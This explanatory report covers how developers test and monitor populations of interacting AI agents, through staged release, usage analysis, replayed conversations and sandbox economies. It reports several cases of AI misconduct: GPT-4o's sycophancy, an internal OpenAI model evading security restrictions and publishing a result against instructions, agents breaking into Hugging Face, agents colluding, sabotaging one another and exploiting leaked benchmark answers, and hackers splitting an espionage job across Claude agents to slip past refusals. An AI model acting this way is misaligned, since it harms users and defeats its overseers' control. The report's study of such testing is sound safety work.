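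These results are theoretical and include no tests of language models. The detailed analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and do not update them. It is unclear whether larger groups would do better or worse. The failure also depends on uncertainty and human error. If the agents knew the true values and the person never made mistakes, asking would always be at least as good as acting.

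Under other assumptions, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop showed in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) that designers can sometimes keep a group corrigible by choosing what its agents are uncertain about. But *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post about a related family of games, warns that minor changes can make a corrigible agent incorrigible, even when it is the only agent. Agrawal and colleagues' work therefore proves that solo tests of corrigibility are not enough to certify a group, but it does not predict how real agents will behave.

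People can also misuse a group of agents even if each agent tends to refuse harmful requests. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking parts and gave these to other Claude agents. An agent that would have refused the whole job could do its part without recognising what it was for.

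### A proposed boundary with no equation

Bisconti and colleagues propose the term *Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon* for the boundary beyond which interacting models become unstable as a group even though each remains aligned. They suggest that its position depends on who communicates with whom, how hard the agents' reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals have drifted apart.

The paper proposes measures for each of these, including the time an error takes to reach half the agents, the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour, and the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs. But the definition includes no equation for combining the measures and no threshold for instability.

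In the example of the spreading idea, by contrast, R = 1 is an exact boundary, and anyone who knows k can calculate which side a population is on. The example also reveals a problem with one proposed measure, the time an idea takes to reach half the agents. With k = 4, a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents, so this time is undefined, although thousands may have adopted the idea. The framework is useful as a list of things to record, but it cannot yet predict which groups will fail.

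### When a small test is enough

A small test works well when agents have little influence on one another. If each failure causes R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including the first. At R = 0.1 the total is 1.11, so a forecast that ignores interaction is only about 10% too low. If the true R is 0.2, the total is 1.25, and the forecast is still usable. An error of 0.1 in R matters far more near R = 1, because the total is 10 at R = 0.9 and has no limit at R = 1.

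To find out how close a population is to a threshold, testers have to measure the connections between agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists what to record: who can address whom, which outputs each agent can see and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they remember, and which tools and scoring rules they share. It recommends changing one of these at a time in a controlled experiment, then comparing the results with data from real use. Designers choose most of these features, so an experiment that identifies the cause of a failure may also suggest how to prevent it.

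The number of contacts depends on how long agents run as well as how often they communicate. An agent that messages two others an hour reaches three in 90 minutes and four in two hours. In the example with an adoption probability of 0.3, extending the time limit from 90 minutes to two hours would raise R from 0.9 to 1.2.

A few very active agents can also make an idea spread more than the average number of contacts suggests. Suppose 95% of agents pass an idea to two others (k = 2) and 5% pass it to 22 (k = 22). The average is still three. If the active agents also receive proportionally more messages, they are much more likely to pick up the idea and pass it on. R then depends on the average of k² divided by the average of k, which is about 9.3, so R is 2.8 instead of 0.9.

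The similarity of the agents matters just as much. An adoption rate of 0.3 could mean that each agent has a 30% chance of accepting any idea, or that all copies accept three ideas in ten and reject the other seven. With k = 3, the average R is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second case each accepted idea has an R of 3 and reaches about 94% of the population. As with correlated failures, a tester can tell these cases apart by trying each idea on many separate copies.

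## What can staged release and the analysis of aggregate usage catch?

Before release, developers have to guess how many agents will run and how often they will interact. They can measure both once people use the model, but by then the agents can do real harm. *Staged release* limits the harm by giving the model to a growing share of users, with a check for problems before each increase.

The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It published the largest in November. OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

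Many companies now keep their most capable models on their own servers, so they can withdraw a version that goes wrong. In a limited preview, they give access to chosen testers or organisations. In a percentage rollout, they give the new version to a random share of users, say 1%, then 10%, then everyone. An *A/B test* uses the same kind of random split to measure what the new version does:

effect = average outcome with the new version − average outcome with the old version

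Chance decides who gets which version, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had gone through several kinds of review before its release.

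| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | None explicitly reported sycophancy; some disliked the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

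A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner. The A/B test had already put the model in front of real users, and they liked it. One change in the update was to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI also uses the same ratings in its A/B tests, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar pattern at Anthropic, where Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or decisions had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

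OpenAI had also tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A tester could have found the sycophancy with one instance, by asking for an opinion on a bad plan, because sycophancy is not an interaction effect. The harm was also common, so the episode is evidence about how well staged release works in a fairly easy case.

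The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model early. Giving experts more say could also hold up harmless updates, because many of those might seem "slightly off" too, and OpenAI does not estimate how often this would happen.

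### How Clio finds patterns across conversations

An A/B test measures only what its designers chose to measure. Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) to find patterns nobody had thought to look for.

1. Clio extracts *facets* from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. A language model writes those that need a summary.
2. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into clusters.
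3. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. A language model arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something narrower.

To protect privacy, Clio prompts the models to leave out private details in the first and third steps. It discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still reveals something private. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep.

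Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right category. In a test on real conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

The most relevant finding from Clio was a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, from many different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and learned from it that Anthropic's existing filters often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation.

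Privacy thresholds limit what Clio can find. In a run on a million conversations with a minimum cluster size of 50, a pattern must occur in at least one conversation in 20,000 to appear. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

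Clio groups similar conversations, so it is suited to finding correlated failures. If a thousand copies made the same mistake, their logs would probably form a cluster. Clio is less suited to finding conflicts between agents. The three agents that sabotaged one another over a programming language had different assignments, so their logs could end up in different clusters. To find such cases, a developer would need to link sessions that used the same server, codebase or web page.

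### Rates from millions of conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could *disempower* the user, by which they mean leading the person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
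|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action that conflicted with their values | 0.018% |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

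A language model assigned the severity levels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so the model could still have often confused "moderate" with "severe". The last two rates in the table are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a year of conversations on which users had sent feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only different kinds of users were sending feedback. Separating these causes would require more than usage records, such as an A/B test.

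OpenAI published estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users in October 2025, but they count people per week, which makes them hard to compare with a share of conversations. Suppose 0.1% of conversations show signs of distress and each user has ten conversations a week. The share of users affected is 0.1% if those users show distress in all ten of their conversations, and 1% if they each show it in only one.

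Measuring rates like these can make A/B tests much more useful. If a new version doubled the rate of severe reality distortion from 0.076% to 0.152%, a test with about 31,000 conversations in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming accurate ratings. A large provider handles far more conversations than that in an hour. In April 2025, OpenAI had more than enough users to detect a large rise in sycophancy, but its A/B test did not measure sycophancy.

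The published figures on agents mostly describe how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and with models that customers reach through its programming interface. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to a forum post repeating the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

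Longer sessions give each agent more time to contact others, but these figures don't show how often agents actually meet.

### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also use past conversations to test a model before anyone has access to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and predicted how often its models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000.

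Replayed conversations are a much better sample of real use than invented questions, and models rarely recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

However, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed. That text comes from conversations with the old model, so a replay misses performative effects, the changes in behaviour that releasing the new model causes. OpenAI acknowledges that people may write different prompts once a new model is out, although it found that imperfect copies of the real operating conditions caused more of the error. When the company replays the work of coding agents, another language model imitates the replies from their tools, so a replay of a thousand agents would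 not show them overloading a shared server.

### Why an early stage can look safe

An A/B test assumes that the version one user has does not affect another user's results. That assumption fails for vaccines, and it also fails when agents interact with each other.

Suppose a share s of the traders in a market use a particular agent, and traders meet at random. The chance that both sides of an encounter use the agent is s². Suppose also that these encounters go wrong 5% of the time, and all others 0.1% of the time.

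| Traders using the agent (s) | Encounters between two agents (s²) | Failure rate for traders with the agent | Failure rate for traders without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.59% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.55% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | – |

At the 1% stage, the A/B test compares failure rates of 0.15% and 0.1%, and a developer might reasonably accept the difference. After full release, the failure rate is more than thirty times as high as in the test.

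The early stage contains evidence of the problem if the developer records who met whom. Of ten million encounters at the 1% stage, about 1,000 are between two agents. About 50 of those go wrong, compared with one at the usual rate. Failures that require three agents are much harder to find this way, because only one in a million random groups of three would consist entirely of agents.

A staged release may give no warning of a shared limit. A rollout to 70% of the users would have gone smoothly on the server that 45 polling agents overloaded.

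Interaction can also distort an A/B test by changing the results of people who don't have the new version. If pricing agents raise their prices by 5% and competitors without agents respond by raising theirs by 4%, the test shows an effect of about 1%, even though buyers pay at least 4% more wherever they shop.

### Randomising whole markets

The usual remedy is to randomise groups of people who affect one another, instead of individuals. Suppose a developer gives the trading agent to everyone in 1% of markets, chosen at random. If the markets are separate and of equal size, the agent reaches as many traders as before, but a hundred times as many encounters, 1% of the total, are between two agents. Pricing software at German petrol stations had its clearest effect in small markets where every station had adopted it, and this design deliberately creates full adoption within the chosen markets.

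The developer can also vary the share, giving the agent to 10% of traders in some markets, half in others and everyone in the rest. This shows how quickly harm grows with s and may reveal a threshold. If there is only one market, the developer can switch all of it between the old and new versions every week. But high prices or notes that agents left may carry over into the next week and make the old version look worse than it is.

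Randomising markets requires many more users for the same precision, because traders in the same market share its conditions. If the results of 100 traders have a correlation of 0.05, they provide about as much information as 17 independent traders, by the same formula as for averaging correlated answers. A test with 10,000 traders in 100 markets therefore provides about as much information as 1,700 independent traders.

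The method also works only if the markets are separate. Petrol markets in different towns mostly are, but coding agents in Canada and Japan may use the same public code library, and every agent on Moltbook could read the same feed. A developer also can't control when its competitors release their agents, which may enter the same markets.

### Harm outside the records

A harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a two-week A/B test. It also will not appear in a study of single conversations if each one looks harmless. For example, a person who gradually stops making their own decisions might have hundreds of ordinary exchanges.

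Attackers can also spread misuse across many sessions, as the hacking group GTG-1002 did in its espionage campaign using Claude. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately fails against this tactic. Anthropic had records of all the sessions in that campaign, but if attackers divide the work between several companies' models, each provider will have records of only some of it.

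Many large groups of agents probably run on business accounts, which Tamkin and colleagues left out of their published results. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some organisations' data, and it excludes those organisations even from safety investigations. With *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no records and cannot withdraw a faulty version the way OpenAI withdrew one of GPT-4o.

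### A staged deployment inside OpenAI

A staged release can start with the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when security restrictions blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around them. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour.

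OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Reviewing the whole sequence matters because individually acceptable actions can together lead to something a user would never have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks.

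Staged release worked much better here than with GPT-4o. There were few users, OpenAI was watching closely, and a broken security restriction is easier to recognise than flattery. But OpenAI assessed its own safeguards and gives no failure rates. It published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were running in tests, so limits on who could use a model did not apply to them.

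One of the incidents also had effects that OpenAI could not undo. The model had found a better way to train a small language model, which is the goal of a public contest on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had been told to post the result only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but it submitted it to the contest. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

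## What would a test of a whole population look like, and would it be enough?

Staged release and usage analysis find a problem only after people have started using a model. A *population-level test* looks for problems earlier by running many interacting instances and scoring what the group does or what happens to its surroundings.

To isolate the effect of interaction, a tester has to compare the group with instances running alone. If one instance breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, at least one of ten independent instances will break it 9.6% of the time. If teams of ten break the rule in 30% of runs on the same kind of work, the larger number of instances can't explain the difference. Correlation between copies can't explain it either, because it would concentrate the violations in fewer runs, so less than 9.6% of runs would contain one.

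### What developers and benchmarks test now

Anthropic already runs teams of instances before release, but it does so to measure their ability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two arrangements. In one, five or ten instances receive the same task and can message one another, and one instance leads. In the other, a lead agent decides how many helpers to start and what to tell each one.

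On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the team of ten agents got 93.6% of questions right, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Five agents worked 5.6 times as fast as one, and ten worked 5.9 times as fast. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent needed.

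Anthropic scored these teams on accuracy, speed and cost, and the card's contents list no safety test of a group. To measure speed, Anthropic calculated each agent's time from the amount of text it processed, at a fixed speed, plus the time its tools took. This deliberately leaves out queues for the computers that run the model, which makes the arrangements easier to compare but hides one population effect, the delay that agents can cause one another in those queues.

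The logs of an ability test can still reveal misconduct, as they did with the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, reports that a recheck of BrowseComp flagged 11 questions that a multi-agent run had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. The recheck also flagged three cases for the best single agent, but these were only the ones an earlier check had missed, so the comparison isn't enough to show that groups find leaked answers more often.

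Academic benchmarks test groups of agents more often than critics of current testing sometimes suggest. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists 40 benchmarks published between 2023 and March 2026. In nine of them, the pressure to behave unsafely comes from interaction between agents, and the survey rates coverage of multi-agent risks as high. But it warns that the number of benchmarks covering a risk often overstates how deeply they test it. Thirty-four of the 40 run in sandboxes, and only one uses live systems.

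A 2025 literature search found 32 papers with multi-agent evaluations, of which 26 measured miscoordination and five measured collusion. All five tests of collusion were party games, such as Werewolf, in which players are supposed to deceive one another. A high score shows that agents can collude, but it is weak evidence of whether they would do so at work. Newer research addresses collusion more directly, though collusion is hard to grade. The 2026 survey cites a finding that a language model used as a judge was not good enough at detecting it.

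Reid and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, finds that interactions between agents add to the risks agents already pose. They count multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

### Testing the system an organisation will run

An organisation that controls all its agents can test them together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give guidance for this case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and recommend testing in stages, gradually increasing the harm a failure could do.

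One of their examples is a company where an HR agent processes new employees, IT agents give them access to systems and finance agents set up their pay. The company could start with invented employees in a simulation. It could then feed the agents real records without letting them act, and finally let them handle a few real cases. At each stage, the guide would have the company look for six kinds of failure:

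- errors that spread from agent to agent
- misunderstood or lost messages
- shared weaknesses among similar models
- conformity
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or want
- conflicts between agents' separate goals

The guide is a set of techniques, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how many failures staged testing would catch. It also focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. An agent that behaved well only when working with invented records would pass the early stages.

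The 2026 study by Reid and colleagues shows why this approach is hard to extend, by sorting deployments according to who governs the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several may share a platform under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. On a shared platform, a full test needs the other organisations' cooperation. On public infrastructure, nobody can assemble the whole population in advance, because nobody knows which agents will be in it.

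### Changing one rule at a time

Instead of reproducing a whole deployment, researchers can look for the mechanism behind one kind of failure. Pierucci and colleagues propose a method with five stages:

1. Choose a risk, such as collusion.
2. State which rules of interaction should be enough to produce it.
3. Build a simulation with those rules and see whether the risk appears.
4. Try out remedies in the same simulation.
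5. Compare the results with data from real use.

One trial of this method tested for *herding*, where agents choose what others have chosen. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items, shuffled each time, and picked items to endorse. The researchers either hid the number of earlier endorsements, showed the real number, or showed a false one.

An item's position in the feed affected agents' choices far more than its popularity. Agents chose almost exclusively from the top few items, even when items lower down had been given a large number of planted endorsements. Among the top items, those with any visible endorsements were more likely to be chosen, but additional endorsements had no consistent further effect.

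This experiment hardly needed a population. The agents had no memory of earlier choices, so a tester could have shown a feed with invented numbers to one instance at a time and found the same habit. The random order also removed a feedback loop that a real feed may have. If endorsements move an item up, an item that starts near the top by chance gets endorsements because of its position, and these keep it there. To find out how much early luck determines what thousands of agents read, a tester would have to run the agents together with that ranking rule.

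### Institutions and markets under attack

A population-level test can also examine an institution agents use, such as a voting system. In a preliminary experiment, ten agents decided together how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds. The researchers compared direct votes, elected representatives and votes that agents could delegate. They told a varying share of the agents, from none to 90%, to reduce the group's resources while seeming reasonable, and measured how much the group had left.

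Decisions broke down only when there were very many saboteurs. But the saboteurs kept drifting back towards cooperation despite their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the voting system was robust or the attackers were weak. The Go program KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers trained an opponent to beat it. A convincing test of a voting system would need attackers that learn from their failures, as KataGo's opponent did.

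The most ambitious proposal, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), is to have agents trade in a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the outside. The paper starts from the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another, without any one of them having it. Testing each agent separately would then miss that ability.

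*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses *permeability* to mean how much the sandbox and the outside world can influence each other. A sealed sandbox is the safest but the least realistic and useful. Every connection added for realism could let harm escape. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a partly open sandbox with every connection monitored, and suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses.

Designers could vary the rules of the market. A small charge for each interaction would discourage rapid polling, and a fee for adding near-duplicate text to a shared database would charge agents for the extra work they cause others who search it. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity rose suddenly. Monitors would track how often agents trade, who controls the computing power, and whether a small set of agents is becoming a tightly connected core. They would also look for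 tasks that a group can do but none of its members can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some warning thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a known limit.

They rely on several layers of defence and acknowledge that this works well only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. But some of the proposed monitors and judges are AI models, so they could share weaknesses with the agents they watch.

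Results from a sandbox economy require less extrapolation than results from a simulated town if the agents later do their real trading in the same market, under the same rules. This doesn't help with agents that operate outside the market. The proposal is also mostly untried, and Tomašev and colleagues write that many of its measures have yet to be fully developed in practice.

### Whether sound agents would be enough

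All of this is expensive, and there is a reasonable case for putting the effort into testing individual models instead. A test of one instance with scripted peers is cheap and repeatable, and it shows which message caused which response. Such a test could have revealed the uneven responses behind the naming game's collective bias, and it can measure how readily an agent adopts an exploit from another.

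Better training of single models has also fixed some group failures, including the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena and much of the ethics gap between single agents and organisations.

Some good dispositions carry over to a group as a matter of logic. If no instance will ever use stolen credentials, no group of those instances will use them either, however its members communicate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have done it the way they did if every one of them had always refused to use stolen credentials or exploit software flaws in other people's systems.

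But this argument works only if the disposition holds in every situation that peers can create and the harm lies in an act that one agent can recognise as wrong. Neither condition is guaranteed. Polling a server 30 times a second is harmless until many others do it, and in the Claude espionage campaign each agent saw only a harmless-looking part of the work. Giving each agent the rule "do not overload the server" doesn't help if it can see only its own requests. The off-switch example shows that two agents together can lack even the willingness to accept correction that each has alone.

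Scripted peers also can't respond to what the tested agent does. Suppose an agent finds a rival undoing its work, and the rival has five plausible replies at each of ten turns. A tester would need almost 10 million scripts to cover every sequence. Running just one more live instance produces a sequence that can really occur. Adding a few live peers is therefore often a better use of money than writing longer scripts, though two or three may still be too few to reveal effects that appear only in larger groups.

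### The same limit, one level up

Population tests can't cover every case either. If ten agents can each run on any of ten models, there are 92,378 possible mixes, before considering who talks to whom or what tools they have. When a developer replaces one of the models with a new version, 48,620 of those mixes are new and untested. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a network's abilities could also rise suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks, even if the agents themselves don't change.

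With larger groups, a tester also gets fewer runs for the same money. Suppose the tester can afford 30,000 runs of a single agent, or the same number of agents divided into groups, and sees no failures. The table shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Agents per group | Number of test runs | Failure rate that no failures would rule out |
|---|---|---|
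| 1 | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 30 | Above 1 in 10 |

The top row covers failures by a single instance, and the other rows cover failures of a whole group. All the rates apply only to groups like the ones tested. Finding no failures in 30 groups of 1,000 instances is therefore weak reassurance, especially if one failure could do great damage.

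This is a good argument against treating population tests as proof of safety, but a weaker one against running them. Many failures are common once agents interact. If a failure occurs in 30% of groups, ten runs have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. Sabotage among Anthropic's older models and price-fixing among its sellers were frequent enough to find this way. Testers can also look for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, for example by choosing mixes of agents and connections that seem likely to fail.

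Developers can also reduce the number of cases they need to test. If the server in the polling example divided its 1,000 requests a second equally among the agents and refused the rest, no number of agents could overload it, so developers wouldn't need to test each number separately. They would still need to test the limit itself, because some agents might not get an answer in time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar limits on communication, using separate sub-markets with monitored gateways between them. Such limits work only where someone has the authority to enforce them, which is again easiest inside one organisation.

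### Reading a model's internals

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model is computing from the activity inside its network, as well as from what it writes. Tomašev and colleagues think this could make it easier to monitor what agents are trying to do. They point to unsolved problems, including whether the explanations match what the model computes and whether the methods work at large scale. They conclude that interpretability cannot yet replace thorough tests of behaviour.

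A group's behavior depends both on how its members respond and on which situations they create for one another. Even perfect interpretability could show only how an instance would respond to any message or situation, including ones no tester had tried, and not which situations the group would create. For example, it might reveal that a model tends to poll a server 30 times a second while waiting, but not that 44 other copies will be using the same server.

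Someone who knew every agent's responses, the starting conditions and all the connections between agents could work out what the group would do. In practice, this would usually mean simulating the group step by step. The tester would still have to choose which of the same enormous number of populations to simulate.

Interpretability could still make a population test more informative. It might show whether agents behaved well only because they recognised a test, or whether a monitor and the agent it watches rely on the same mistaken reasoning. It could also help explain a failure afterwards. The written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not settle how much they were following their peers and how much they were just using a method that worked. A reliable view of their internals might have.
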